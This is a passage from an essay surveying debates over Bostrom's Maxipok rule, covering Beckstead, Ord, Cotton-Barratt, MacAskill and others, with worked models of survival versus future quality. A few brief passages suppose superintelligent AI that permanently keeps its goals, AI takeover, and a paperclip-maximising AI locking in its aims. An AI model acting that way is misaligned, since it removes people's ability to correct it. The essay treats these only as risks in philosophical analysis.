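and the other gains 0.05 × (1 − c). Survival is the better choice only when c is above about 82 per cent. If the second project would improve the future by only 0.01, however, survival wins whenever c is above 37.5 per cent.

A person with only moderate confidence in convergence could sensibly follow Maxipok if good trajectory changes are hard to find. Beckstead was right that judging whether they are requires evidence about particular projects, which the argument from astronomical numbers does not supply, but he had no such evidence either. He had shown that the argument was incomplete. Bostrom identified an assumption that would complete it but gave little reason to believe that assumption.

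In the dissertation, Beckstead still called work on existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even if we know very little about what that future will be like. According to a summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he still favours both reducing extinction risk and making other beneficial trajectory changes in his 2019 chapter on the subject.

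### The exchange about thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long argued for work on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the post was too abstract. In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, he said that Maxipok rested both on the size of the future and on practical features of existential risks, which produce "ubiquitous threshold effects". In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, killing the last thousand people on Earth is much worse than killing everyone except those thousand, because only the first ends human history.

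Yudkowsky's main example was building superintelligent AI, which he described as a pass-fail test. He expected a sufficiently advanced AI to keep its goals permanently, leaving no chance to correct mistakes afterwards. If its designers succeeded in building it to work out what is good, instead of giving it a fixed list of values, it would have the power and knowledge to fix whatever else was wrong with the world. Making the designers slightly nicer people would then add very little. If they failed, he expected value to fall very quickly, so that even minor-sounding errors would probably kill everyone.

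This gives a mechanism for the two groups of futures, which Bostrom's remark about asymptotes did not. It also does not require civilisations in general to improve themselves, since one AI would make the improvements. But it assumes that a single AI system will gain enough power to override everything that came before. Beckstead agreed that such thresholds might be important. He also thought that more decentralised futures were possible, with competing groups, markets or democracies, and that continuous changes might matter a great deal in them.

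Another commenter doubted that any smaller change could last, because far more intelligent descendants could alter anything they disliked. The commenter expected today's political systems and religions to be irrelevant in five thousand years. The exception would be something like a tyrannical constitution that technology enforced for ever, but that would already be an existential catastrophe.

Beckstead later apologised for his first answer, which he described as defensive. He conceded that people alive at the time would probably find and fix most flaws in their civilisation if they had the right values, but he tentatively suggested some exceptions. A constitution might unfairly favour certain groups and require such a large majority to amend that it is never reformed. Or early wealth might determine who gets the resources of space, permanently leaving a smaller share to people who would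 use them well. In each case the future would be some fraction worse without being a catastrophe. He admitted that he had no quantitative argument for how much such cases matter.

### The 2014 restatement

In a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, Beckstead argued that lasting changes are important, without assuming that it is good to create extra people. He started from Parfit's case of a community that can either conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. Because the choice affects who is born, nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet it seems clear that the community should conserve its resources.

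Beckstead thought that, other things being equal, ensuring that N people have better lives than whoever would otherwise have been in their position is N times as good as doing so for one person. He called this the Principle of Scale. It implies that if the future is expected to contain vast numbers of people, a lasting improvement in their quality of life is vastly important.

This adds to the case against Maxipok. Someone who sees no value in creating new people, and so does not count survival and quality toward the same total, can still accept the Principle of Scale. That person has a very strong reason to improve the far future but only ordinary reasons to ensure there is one.

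Some philosophers would reject the principle because they think additional lives, or benefits to them, matter less when many people already exist. Beckstead also assumed that we can improve life for an overwhelming number of future people, and counted this among the most questionable steps in his argument. If later generations would reach the same quality of life whatever we did, their number would make no difference.

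## New ways to describe better and worse long-run futures, 2014 to 2024

Beckstead had compared a handful of ways to affect the far future, with rough numbers for each. Over the next decade, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to describe the possibilities more systematically, beginning with definitions. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined existential catastrophe in terms of expected value, as Greaves later did. It also introduced a counterpart, existential hope, meaning the chance of something extremely good happening. According to *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, a blog post about the report, they called such an event an "existential eucatastrophe". Under Maxipok, such an event does not count as an improvement if the world was already heading for an acceptable future.

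### Value as the area under a curve

Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a graph. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve shows how much value humanity is producing per year at each moment. On a simple utilitarian theory, the height would be all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If v̄ is the average height and T is the number of years humanity has left, the total is

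V = v̄ × T.

To add up value like this, Ord has to assume that we can measure it at least roughly and that each piece belongs to a particular time. Many theories allow this, including some on which extra people matter less when the population is already large. But a theory that ranks histories by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not fit, because that average doesn't belong to any particular time. Ord also counts value equally whenever it occurs. Economists often discount future money because they expect people to be richer and so get less out of each dollar, but that reason does not apply when the curve already measures value.

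He then asks how a small change today could alter the curve. We can work out the value of four simple changes from a few features of the curve, without knowing its whole shape.

An *advancement* shifts the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage d years sooner. Suppose that something outside our control fixes the end date, such as the stars burning out. Humanity then skips d years at today's level and gets d extra years at the final level, so the change is worth about

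(v(T) − v(0)) × d,

where v(0) is the height of the curve now and v(T) its height at the end. The length of the future does not appear in this formula. Bringing everything forward by a year is worth one year at the final level minus one year at today's, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion.

Advancing progress might also bring extinction closer. *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, an essay from Forethought, gives the example of a technology like nuclear weapons, but more accessible and more destructive, which inevitably leads to extinction soon after people discover it. If humanity discovers it d years sooner, extinction also comes d years sooner. The only effect is to lose d years at today's value per year, v(0), so the advancement is worth −v(0) × d. It could still be good if skipping those years let humanity avoid the risks it would have run during them.

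A *speed-up* compresses the curve. For example, humanity might achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, and so on. If g is the factor by which progress speeds up (here 1.01), the change is worth about

(v(T) − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × T

with a fixed end date, and −v̄ × (1 − 1/g) × T if the end comes sooner in proportion. Real examples are hard to find. The agricultural revolution made progress much faster, but it happened independently in at least five parts of the world, so a people who started it earlier would only have caused an advancement. Ord thinks the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, is a better candidate.

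A *gain* raises the curve by a fixed amount at every moment and is worth that amount multiplied by T. Saving a species or a work of art might be a gain, if its value is proportional to how long it lasts.

An *enhancement* raises the curve by a fixed proportion. If every moment of the future becomes 1 per cent better, the total value also rises by 1 per cent. Improvements in values or institutions could work this way, because a larger civilisation would have more to gain from them.

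The table compares these changes using invented figures. Humanity now produces 10 units of value a year and has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the dangers of the near future. If it survives, it will last a million years and produce 100 units a year on average and 110 a year at the end, so that future is worth 100 million units.

| Change | Expected gain if the end date is fixed | Expected gain if faster progress brings the end forward |
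|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 80 | −8 |
| Speed-up of 0.1% | about 8,000 | about −80,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 units a year | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| One more percentage point of survival | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a surviving humanity lasted a billion years instead, with the same values per year, every figure except the two for the advancement would be a thousand times larger. The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, so the table does not show which change to work on.

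### Risk reduction as a proportional improvement

The last row of the table uses Ord's simplified model of existential risk, in which a catastrophe may happen in our own time and leaves nothing of value. If the chance of survival is 0.8 and a surviving future is worth V, the expected value of the future is 0.8V. Cutting the risk by one percentage point raises this to 0.81V, a gain of 0.01V. An enhancement that made every surviving future 1.25 per cent better would gain the same amount:

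0.8 × 0.0125 × V = 0.01V.

Both changes multiply the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. In general, raising the chance of survival from p to p + x is worth as much as increasing the value of surviving futures by the proportion x/p. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as a 2 per cent increase in that value if the chance starts at 0.5, and a 10 per cent increase if it starts at 0.1.

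This makes Beckstead's comparison exact. Since V cancels out, the result does not depend on how long the future is.

Advancements rarely compete with reducing existential risk. The one-year advancement in the table is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by slightly less than one in a million. Ord estimates that advancing all of civilisation by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive. In the online discussion of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he guesses that the small group of people working on existential risk has already reduced it by one in a million.

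MacAskill pointed out in the same discussion that some delays could be much longer than a year. A disaster that sent civilisation back to pre-industrial technology might delay progress by thousands of years. He also calculated that if alien civilisations are spreading through space, humanity might lose about a millionth of the resources within its reach for every year it waits. On that figure, preventing a delay of a thousand years would save about 0.1 per cent of the value of the future.

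Ord got a much lower figure. He calculated that if civilisations arise about a billion light years apart and spread at close to the speed of light, a year's delay loses about one part in 300 million, so a thousand years loses about 0.0003 per cent. If we are alone, the expansion of the universe still carries galaxies out of reach, but the loss is only about one part in five billion a year. None of these figures is large enough to make delay the main concern.

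The one exception is when value keeps growing exponentially until the very end. Bringing everything forward by a year then makes every future moment better by the same proportion, so an advancement becomes an enhancement. Ord doubts that value could grow like that for so long. MacAskill worried that such a future would be so valuable that even a tiny chance of it might dominate the calculation. Both disliked this argument but had no principled way to dismiss it.

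### Whether the improvement would have happened anyway

An enhancement is worth this much only if it lasts and later generations would not have made it themselves. Ord considers this a serious problem for many proposed enhancements. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else would soon have made the same improvement. If we ignore the value of having it earlier, the improvement must then make surviving futures 12.5 per cent better, rather than 1.25 per cent, to match a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. Risk reduction mostly avoids this discount because nobody can later reverse an extinction.

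MacAskill thought the chapter had dealt with enhancements too hastily. Later generations may fail to make an improvement because they don't want it. He imagined one future run by hedonists, who think that only pleasure and suffering matter, and another run by people who think that getting what one wants is what matters. If the hedonists would in fact create more value, there is still no obvious reason to expect the other group to convert. In his view, we can expect improvements to happen anyway only if future people will work out the moral truth and act on it.

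Ord replied that he might count permanent control by the second group as an existential catastrophe, because it would lock the world into a mistaken moral theory. He suggested that MacAskill look for examples that were smaller or only partly locked in.

This reply covers fewer cases than it seems to. In a note to the chapter, Ord puts the most that could remain after an existential catastrophe at about a tenth of V. If the mistaken theory produced half as much value as the correct one, the loss would be enormous and permanent, but far too small to count as an existential catastrophe by this standard. MacAskill's example would then be the kind of case that Maxipok misses.

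MacAskill also wanted to keep the two parts of the formula V = v̄ × T separate. He thought T was probably either short, because humanity dies out within the next thousand years or so, or very long. But v̄ might be anything from the worst possible level to the best. It therefore makes sense to look only for drastic changes in T, but to look for smaller changes in v̄ as well. The term "existential risk" covers drastic changes in both, which obscures this difference. He thought survival would matter more if surviving societies were very likely to converge on the right moral views, or if value had a low upper limit that nearly all of them would reach. Quality would matter more if other civilisations, from Earth or elsewhere, would otherwise use the same resources about as well as we would.

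Another participant added that raising v̄ is always good, whereas raising T is good only if the future is better than nothing. Ord acknowledged that futures far worse than extinction do not fit his simple model, which scores every catastrophe as zero. He said the changes in the chapter that excited him most were existential risk reduction and then enhancements.

### Cotton-Barratt's great futures

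Cotton-Barratt posted his essay *Beyond Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2024. The essay reaches a similar ranking of priorities from a different picture of long-run futures. He said his thinking was incomplete and had been for years.

He asks us to picture all possible futures stacked from best to worst. Each kind of future takes up a share of the stack equal to its probability, and a curve shows how good each one is. *Non-futures*, which are worth almost nothing, take up a reasonable share. So do *great futures*, which are all about equally good and far better than nearly everything else. *Hellish futures* are very bad but fairly unlikely. *Fine futures* and *bad futures* also take up a reasonable share, but their values are tiny compared with those of great or hellish futures.

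That leaves little probability for futures worth, say, half as much as a great one. Cotton-Barratt thinks these would mostly be worlds where different groups had divided up the reachable universe. He expects trade to make such futures less likely and sets them aside.

Apart from the hellish futures, this is close to what MacAskill and Assadi later called Dichotomy. Bostrom had only suggested that good civilisations might end up on the best track. Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect a cluster of great futures. A civilisation has to get many decisions right, and it is extremely unlikely to get them all right by luck. So if a future is great, some process must have been making good decisions systematically, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right.

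Suppose there are twenty independent yes-or-no decisions, and getting any of them wrong loses most of the value. Someone tossing a coin each time would get all twenty right about once in a million tries. A process that was right 99 per cent of the time would get them all right in about 82 per cent of cases, but one that was right 90 per cent of the time would do so in only about 12 per cent. A fairly good process would therefore probably lose most of the value unless it could also correct its mistakes.

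Cotton-Barratt adds that the value of a great future depends mostly on how many resources it can use, and he doubts that this amount varies much. Delay reduces that value by only a small fraction, as Bostrom had argued in 2003. He also mostly accepts that careful moral reflection tends to converge, though he says a weaker assumption would be enough, namely that given what we know now, we have no strong preference between several adequate ways of making decisions.

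One reader suggested that there could be many clusters instead of one. Humanity might stay on Earth, use the energy of a single star, settle one galaxy or settle many, and each step would multiply the value enormously. Cotton-Barratt answered that a civilisation with good ways of reflecting should achieve a large fraction of what was physically within its reach. This is plausible if the civilisation cares about total value and faces no lasting obstacle. But an otherwise wise society that saw no point in settling other galaxies would fall far short of his great futures.

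### How far ahead people can plan

Telling people to aim for a great future is not very helpful if they cannot see how to get there. Cotton-Barratt compares the future to a landscape in fog and describes two horizons. The *planning horizon*, usually less than twenty years away, is roughly as far as we can prepare for specific events. The *foresight horizon* is the point beyond which we mostly cannot predict the effects of our actions at all. He finds it hard to reason about anything more than a thousand years away, and thinks the limit may be much nearer, especially if technological change accelerates.

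The exceptions are states that tend to last once the world has entered them. These states have basins of attraction, which are sets of starting points that all lead towards the same end state. Extinction is the clearest case. We know almost nothing about the year 100,000, but if humanity dies out this century, we can be fairly sure that it will still be extinct then. Cotton-Barratt sees this as the basis for Maxipok. If we can't foresee any of our other effects beyond the foresight horizon, we can at least try to make sure that the world has not fallen into an existential catastrophe by then.

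He then describes a second basin, which he calls the "basin of good reflective governance". If the world came under the control of a decision-making process good enough to recognise its own faults, that process would have a strong reason to avoid traps and to hand over to a process at least as good. Over time the world should reach a great future, even if nobody at the start could say what that future would look like. His idea is close to what some writers call the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible, but he does not assume that reflection would be a separate period. It might continue for ever as new questions came up.

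So he proposes making it more likely that the world enters this basin before the foresight horizon, as a second aim alongside Maxipok.

We can add the second aim without giving up Dichotomy. Let p be the probability that humanity reaches the foresight horizon without an existential catastrophe, and let q be the probability that it then achieves a great future. If every great future is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the expected value is p × q. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, this is 0.4. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.005, but raising q by the same amount adds 0.008. A person who considers only p will miss the better option, even though every future in this example is worth either 0 or 1.

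The example also connects the two frameworks, because raising q from 0.5 to 0.51 multiplies expected value by 1.02, as a 2 per cent enhancement would in Ord's terms. The increase comes from a higher chance that a surviving civilisation ends up with a great future, rather than from any individual future becoming 2 per cent better.

A defender of Maxipok could reply that q was already part of the rule. Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but got permanently stuck in a future worth 2 per cent of a great one, so maximising the probability of an OK outcome would mean maximising p × q. I think this reads Bostrom's definition correctly, and it makes the disagreement mainly practical. Someone who lists specific dangers and tries to reduce each one will probably work on p, but the world could get past every danger on the list without settling whether the future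 will be great or merely fine.

### Why not to build it yet

Cotton-Barratt does not want anyone to set up this kind of governance soon. We do not know what a good reflective process needs, and a flawed one could be just as hard to leave as a good one. His examples include a thoughtful AI that cares only about making paperclips and a dictatorship that reflects carefully on its aims but leaves out something valuable. Both might last indefinitely, and he expects such worlds mostly to turn into fine or bad futures.

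He worries more about leaving out something necessary than about including too much, since a good process could discard what it didn't need. But he concedes that some ingredients might be "cancerous" and corrupt the process from inside. He admits that he has an intuition but no argument that the good basin is wide enough for people with different starting points to reach it. If the basin were very narrow, q would be tiny and might be very hard to raise.

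For now, he favours changes that make a good process more likely without choosing one. These include more truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and concern for acting morally, as well as research into what good reflective governance would involve. Their effects would come after the planning horizon but before the foresight horizon. In a follow-up, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, he suggests prioritising AI that helps people negotiate, trust one another and make wiser decisions.

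This resembles the broad work Beckstead recommended, but Cotton-Barratt is much less interested in making lasting improvements directly. He thinks most stable states other than good reflective governance would stop people from reconsidering things later. It might be possible to lock in protection against a particular risk without deciding anything else, but he guesses that reducing the risk over the next few centuries would usually be at least as good.

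His picture of possible futures helps to explain this. Take the same values of p and q, and suppose that a surviving civilisation that misses a great future scores 0.02. Making all of these lesser futures 50 per cent better, so that they score 0.03, would gain

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.004.

Raising q by half a percentage point would gain about as much. If the improvement permanently fixed some institution in place, and this made a great future even one percentage point less likely, it would do more harm than good. This conclusion depends on the lesser futures' low score. If they scored 0.4, making them 50 per cent better would gain 0.08, and q would have to fall by more than ten percentage points to cancel that gain.

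## Whether a near-best future is a narrow target, 2025

In his exchange with Ord, MacAskill said that the quality of a surviving future might fall anywhere between the worst possible and the best. In August 2025, he gave rough estimates of that quality in *Better Futures*, the first essay in a series of the same name. He defines *Surviving* (S) as the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, and *Flourishing* (F) as the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future as a whole is S times F.

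MacAskill puts S above 0.8 and F below 0.1. If they are exactly 0.8 and 0.1, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Perfect survival (S = 1) would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02, while perfect quality (F = 1) would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

In general, the second gain is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S) times the first. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, this ratio ranges from 1.9, when S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, to 9,801, when S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. Its final estimate is roughly 100.

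These ratios compare the sizes of two problems, not how easily either can be reduced. A ratio of 36 means that closing 1 per cent of the gap in survival is worth as much as closing about 0.03 per cent of the gap in quality. Closing that smaller share could still be harder, and MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving quality the strongest argument against his own view. The ratio also depends on the benchmark. If the best feasible future were twice as good as we had thought, and likely futures stayed as they were, F would fall to 0.05 and the ratio would rise to 76, even though improving the future would be no easier.

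Forethought adds that catastrophe may be most likely in the worlds whose futures would be worth least. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 0.19 and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 0.01 and a 38 per cent risk. The odds are then 38 to 2 that someone who prevents a catastrophe has done so in the badly run world, so the future they have saved is worth only 0.019 on average. Removing all the risk would add 0.0038, instead of the 0.02 it would add if risk and F were unrelated. The correlation could also run the other way. If computers can produce far more intelligence per calculation than we expect, an AI takeover is more likely, but a good future would also contain more value.

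None of this refutes Dichotomy, because F is an average. An F of 0.1 could mean that nearly all surviving futures score about 0.1, or that one in ten scores 1 and the rest score close to 0. In the second case, as with Cotton-Barratt's great futures, raising F could still count as following Maxipok, although Forethought counts a future as a catastrophe only if it scores within 0.001 of zero. To tell which case is more likely, we need to know why surviving futures might fall short, and by how much.

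### Catastrophes that nobody notices

F would be high if most surviving futures were near-best without anyone aiming for that, or if people deliberately steered towards a small target and hit it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only the first possibility. They ask how many surviving futures would achieve even half the value of the best feasible one if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome.

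Moorhouse and MacAskill cite history as a reason to doubt that a near-best future is an easy target. Since the beginnings of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank by birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame prevailing moral beliefs for this, rather than poverty, and note that the wrong was often not obvious even to the victims. They think we are in a similar position now. Tens of billions of farmed animals a year live in misery, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. People who don't care about animals often see some other catastrophe, such as children dying of preventable diseases, 70 million abortions a year, the destruction of ecosystems or the loss of religious faith.

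These outlooks contradict each other, so the world can't be failing in all of these ways. But on almost any of them, a society can lose a great deal of value while most of its members think things are broadly fine. The historical evidence is also limited, because past societies were poor and ignorant compared with what future societies may be. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that greater wealth and knowledge might remove today's moral flaws automatically.

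They therefore imagine a future that already has both. In their *common-sense utopia*, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. People can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

Even this future might miss most of the value that was possible. It is small, and a flourishing galaxy could contain billions of times as much value as one solar system. It may also have the wrong population. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a few superb lives could be far worse than a vast number of moderately good ones, though other theories reverse that ranking.

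The legal status of artificial minds raises another problem. If the law treats them as property, their lives may be much worse than they could have been. If they can vote, they may soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster on the view that distinctively human values matter. Theories of wellbeing also have very different implications once people can design new kinds of mind. A civilisation might fill space with beings that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. This would be close to ideal if only experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship, knowledge and freedom matter too.

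The patience of future decision-makers also matters. If they discount later value by 2 per cent a year, everything more than 300 years ahead counts, in total, for about an eighth as much as the present year, so they could give up nearly the whole future and still approve of the result.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't take a side on these questions. They say there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views, and that the inhabitants of a flawed future might be perfectly content with it.

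### A product of many factors

A single flaw can do so much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors rather than a sum. A person with a good job, good friends and severe chronic pain has only one problem, but their life may be closer to an average one than to the best. *No Easy Eutopia* gives a simple model in which each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth

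0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. One better than 99.9 per cent scores about 0.48, which the essay uses as the score of the best feasible future in this example. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half that score. The average future achieves between 6 and 7 per cent of the best, close to MacAskill's figure for F.

The model illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it, since the result depends on untested assumptions. With 20 factors instead of five, the average future would be worth less than 1 per cent of the best feasible one. If each of the five factors had to lie between 0.8 and 1, even the worst future would be worth 33 per cent of the best.

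The assumption that the factors are independent matters just as much. A society wise enough to treat artificial minds well may also be wise about population and space. If all five factors always took the same value, about 13 per cent of futures would achieve half of the best feasible value, rather than the 1.5 per cent expected if they were independent. Cotton-Barratt's cluster of great futures relied on the same reasoning, that one good process would get nearly everything right.

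Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to explain why utopia feels closer than it is. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they could get one more thing, then get it and find something else missing. We may picture ideal societies in the same way. This gives some reason to distrust the feeling that a near-best future is within reach, though it can't show how far away one is.

### Easygoing and fussy views

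The size of the target depends on what is valuable. *No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view *easygoing* if many likely futures come close to the best on that view, and *fussy* if very few do. As a rough threshold, a view is fussy if fewer than 1 per cent of futures in which humanity survives would reach half of the best feasible value, assuming people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

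A near-best future is a narrow target under total utilitarianism and any other view on which value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Humanity might be able to reach 20 billion galaxies, in which case a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a society that settled every reachable galaxy would have to use most of its resources in nearly the best way to achieve a near-best future.

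On such views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this hard to believe and may suspect that value has an upper limit.

### A low ceiling on value

If the ceiling is low enough, most surviving futures might come close to it. Extinction would then be worth nothing, nearly everything else would be worth almost the maximum, and Dichotomy would be true. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers this defence of Maxipok in the form of bounded total utilitarianism. If v₁(o), v₂(o) and so on are the wellbeing of each individual in outcome o, the value of that outcome is

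V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o)),

where f always rises as total wellbeing rises but never passes an upper limit. One such function is tanh, a curve that climbs almost in a straight line from zero and then flattens out below 1.

The main intuition for a ceiling on value comes from the common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Assadi can't think of any future so good that it would be worth trading this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. But turning down that gamble only commits someone to scoring the utopia above 0.001, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. For the utopia to count as near-best, a guarantee of it must be at least as good as a 90 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Some people will accept this too, but it is a much stronger claim.

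A ceiling on value also helps with some puzzles about tiny probabilities. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, so someone maximising it would pay any amount to play. If value has a ceiling, no prize is good enough to justify a large sacrifice when the chance of winning is small enough.

The ceiling supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world has not nearly reached it already. If the world had nearly reached it, humanity's future would have little left to add, and the case for longtermism would fail. The table shows why this is restrictive. In it, one unit of total wellbeing is one common-sense utopia, and everything so far is assumed to add up to 0.001 units. Each score is the fraction of the ceiling reached,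 given by tanh(x/k), where x is total wellbeing and a larger k means a higher ceiling relative to the value of each life.

| Setting of k | Everything so far | Common-sense utopia | A tenth of reachable stars | All reachable stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Only the middle row gives the right pattern. If the utopia has to score at least 0.9 and the world so far at most 0.1, k must lie between about 0.01 and 0.7, which is a narrow range given the roughly 10²² star systems within reach. Someone who trusts the intuition about utopia can use it to choose this range, but nothing else about having a ceiling supports that choice.

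### Why a large universe matters

*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that bounded theories, which put a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, are not *separable*. A theory is separable if things that stay the same whatever we do don't affect how it ranks our options. Under a bounded theory, the wellbeing of ancient societies or distant aliens can change what we ought to do today.

For example, let V = x/(1 + x), another function with a ceiling of 1. Suppose we can add one unit of wellbeing for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of adding ten. If nothing else exists, the certain unit is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.45, so we should take the certain unit. If alien civilisations we will never meet have already produced 100 units, the certain unit adds 0.000097 and the gamble adds 0.00045 on average, so we should gamble.

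The gamble is now about 4.6 times as good as the certain unit, compared with exactly five times without a ceiling. A small stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so if humanity can change only a small part of the universe's total value, a person who believes in a ceiling will act much like a person who doesn't. The common-sense utopia is then once again a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve. Cosmologists think the universe is far larger than the part we can see, perhaps infinite, which makes a large amount of alien life likely.

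This argument works only if the curve flattens slowly, as x/(1 + x) does. It fails for tanh, the example in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Near the top of tanh, each added unit closes the same proportion of the remaining gap to the ceiling, however much wellbeing there is elsewhere. Someone using tanh(x) would take the certain unit whether there were 100 units in the background or none. A defender of the low ceiling could therefore choose a curve like this, but they would need a reason to think value follows it, and our intuitions about utopia are too rough to distinguish between curves.

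In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove related results for theories on which value is not a simple sum. One such theory is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. Suppose ten billion people have wellbeing 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or leave them at 1 and add a trillion people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first option gives an average of 2 and the second just under 1.5. The first option is therefore better on this view, and would be however many people we could add at 1.5.

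Suppose that a million billion other people exist whatever we do, also with wellbeing 1. The first option raises the overall average by about 0.00001 and the second by about 0.0005, so adding people is now roughly 50 times as good. In the limit, average utilitarians should act as if each new life were worth its wellbeing minus the average elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for variable value views, on which extra lives add less and less as the population grows. Some theories behave differently. For example, one that gives sharply less weight to people who rank higher in wellbeing ends up giving absolute priority to the worse off.

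Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past animals and distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. They think this strengthens the case for preventing existential catastrophe, because the number of future people then matters on many more theories. But it also counts against Maxipok, because it makes the difference between a small good future and a vast one important, and Dichotomy requires that difference to be negligible. If lives elsewhere are better on average than ours will be, average utilitarians may have reason to regret our survival.

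One way to keep the low ceiling is to apply it only to the difference that humanity makes. *No Easy Eutopia* finds this implausible because it can favour an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose that aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Under one option, humanity adds 1 unit in both cases, so the total is 1 or 11. Under the other, humanity adds 11.1 units if the aliens produced 0 and removes 8.9 if they produced 10, so the total is 11.1 or 1.1. The second option is better for the universe. But if a low ceiling applies to humanity's contribution, the first option ranks higher, because adding 11.1 is hardly better than adding 1, while removing 8.9 is much worse.

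Whether such a view is fussy also depends on how it combines good and bad things. Suppose that humanity settles 10²² star systems, filling all but one with flourishing lives and the last with misery. The same share of the world's wealth, about $400 trillion, would be roughly four millionths of a cent. If good and bad things each have their own curve, the good part scores almost 1. If one star system of good lives is enough to score at least 0.5, and the curve for bad things is a mirror image, the bad part scores −0.5 or less. The total is then at most about half of the maximum, so the view is fussy about even a tiny proportion of misery.

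The alternative is to subtract bad from good first and apply the ceiling to the result. This view is easygoing, since the settled universe above would score almost 1. But if galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would lift the whole from no better than extinction to near-best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a tiny change shouldn't matter so much. They conclude that easygoing views exist but are a small and rather implausible part of the range of views.

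### Futures worse than extinction

Survival is worth having only if the future is better than nothing, which Forethought assumes by taking F to be positive.

A ceiling on value makes this assumption harder to defend, because badness does not seem to have a similar limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia" in which all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. Suppose the only way to avoid it is a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or create an infernotopia ten times as large. If the larger one is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. (The paper states this condition the wrong way round.) This seems reasonable to MacAskill and Assadi, but making a wonderful society ten times larger does not seem to make it close to ten times better.

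If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, the bad futures no longer form a cluster at zero. They spread out far below it, and the best available action might be to make one of them less terrible. The effect on expected value is more dramatic. Let the common-sense utopia score about 1, close to the ceiling. A future that devoted all 10²² reachable star systems to suffering would score around −10²². With a probability q of that future, and a good future otherwise, the expected value of survival is roughly

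1 − q × 10²².

On this view, preventing extinction has negative expected value if q is more than one in 10²², even though Maxipok recommends it. If q is one in a billion billion, the expected value is about −10,000. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a reason to doubt that a ceiling on value can support Maxipok. The result would change if aliens would otherwise settle the same stars and were even more likely to create a future this bad.

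Adding a floor, so that badness also has a limit, avoids the calculation, but further suffering would then hardly count in a world already close to the floor. In such a world, if good and bad had separate curves, it could be right to add any amount of torture for the sake of a little happiness.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of bad lives. Their reasoning was that if a life is worse than nothing when the person living it would rather die, and people can end their lives, few such lives would be likely to continue. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates to threaten people who care about it.

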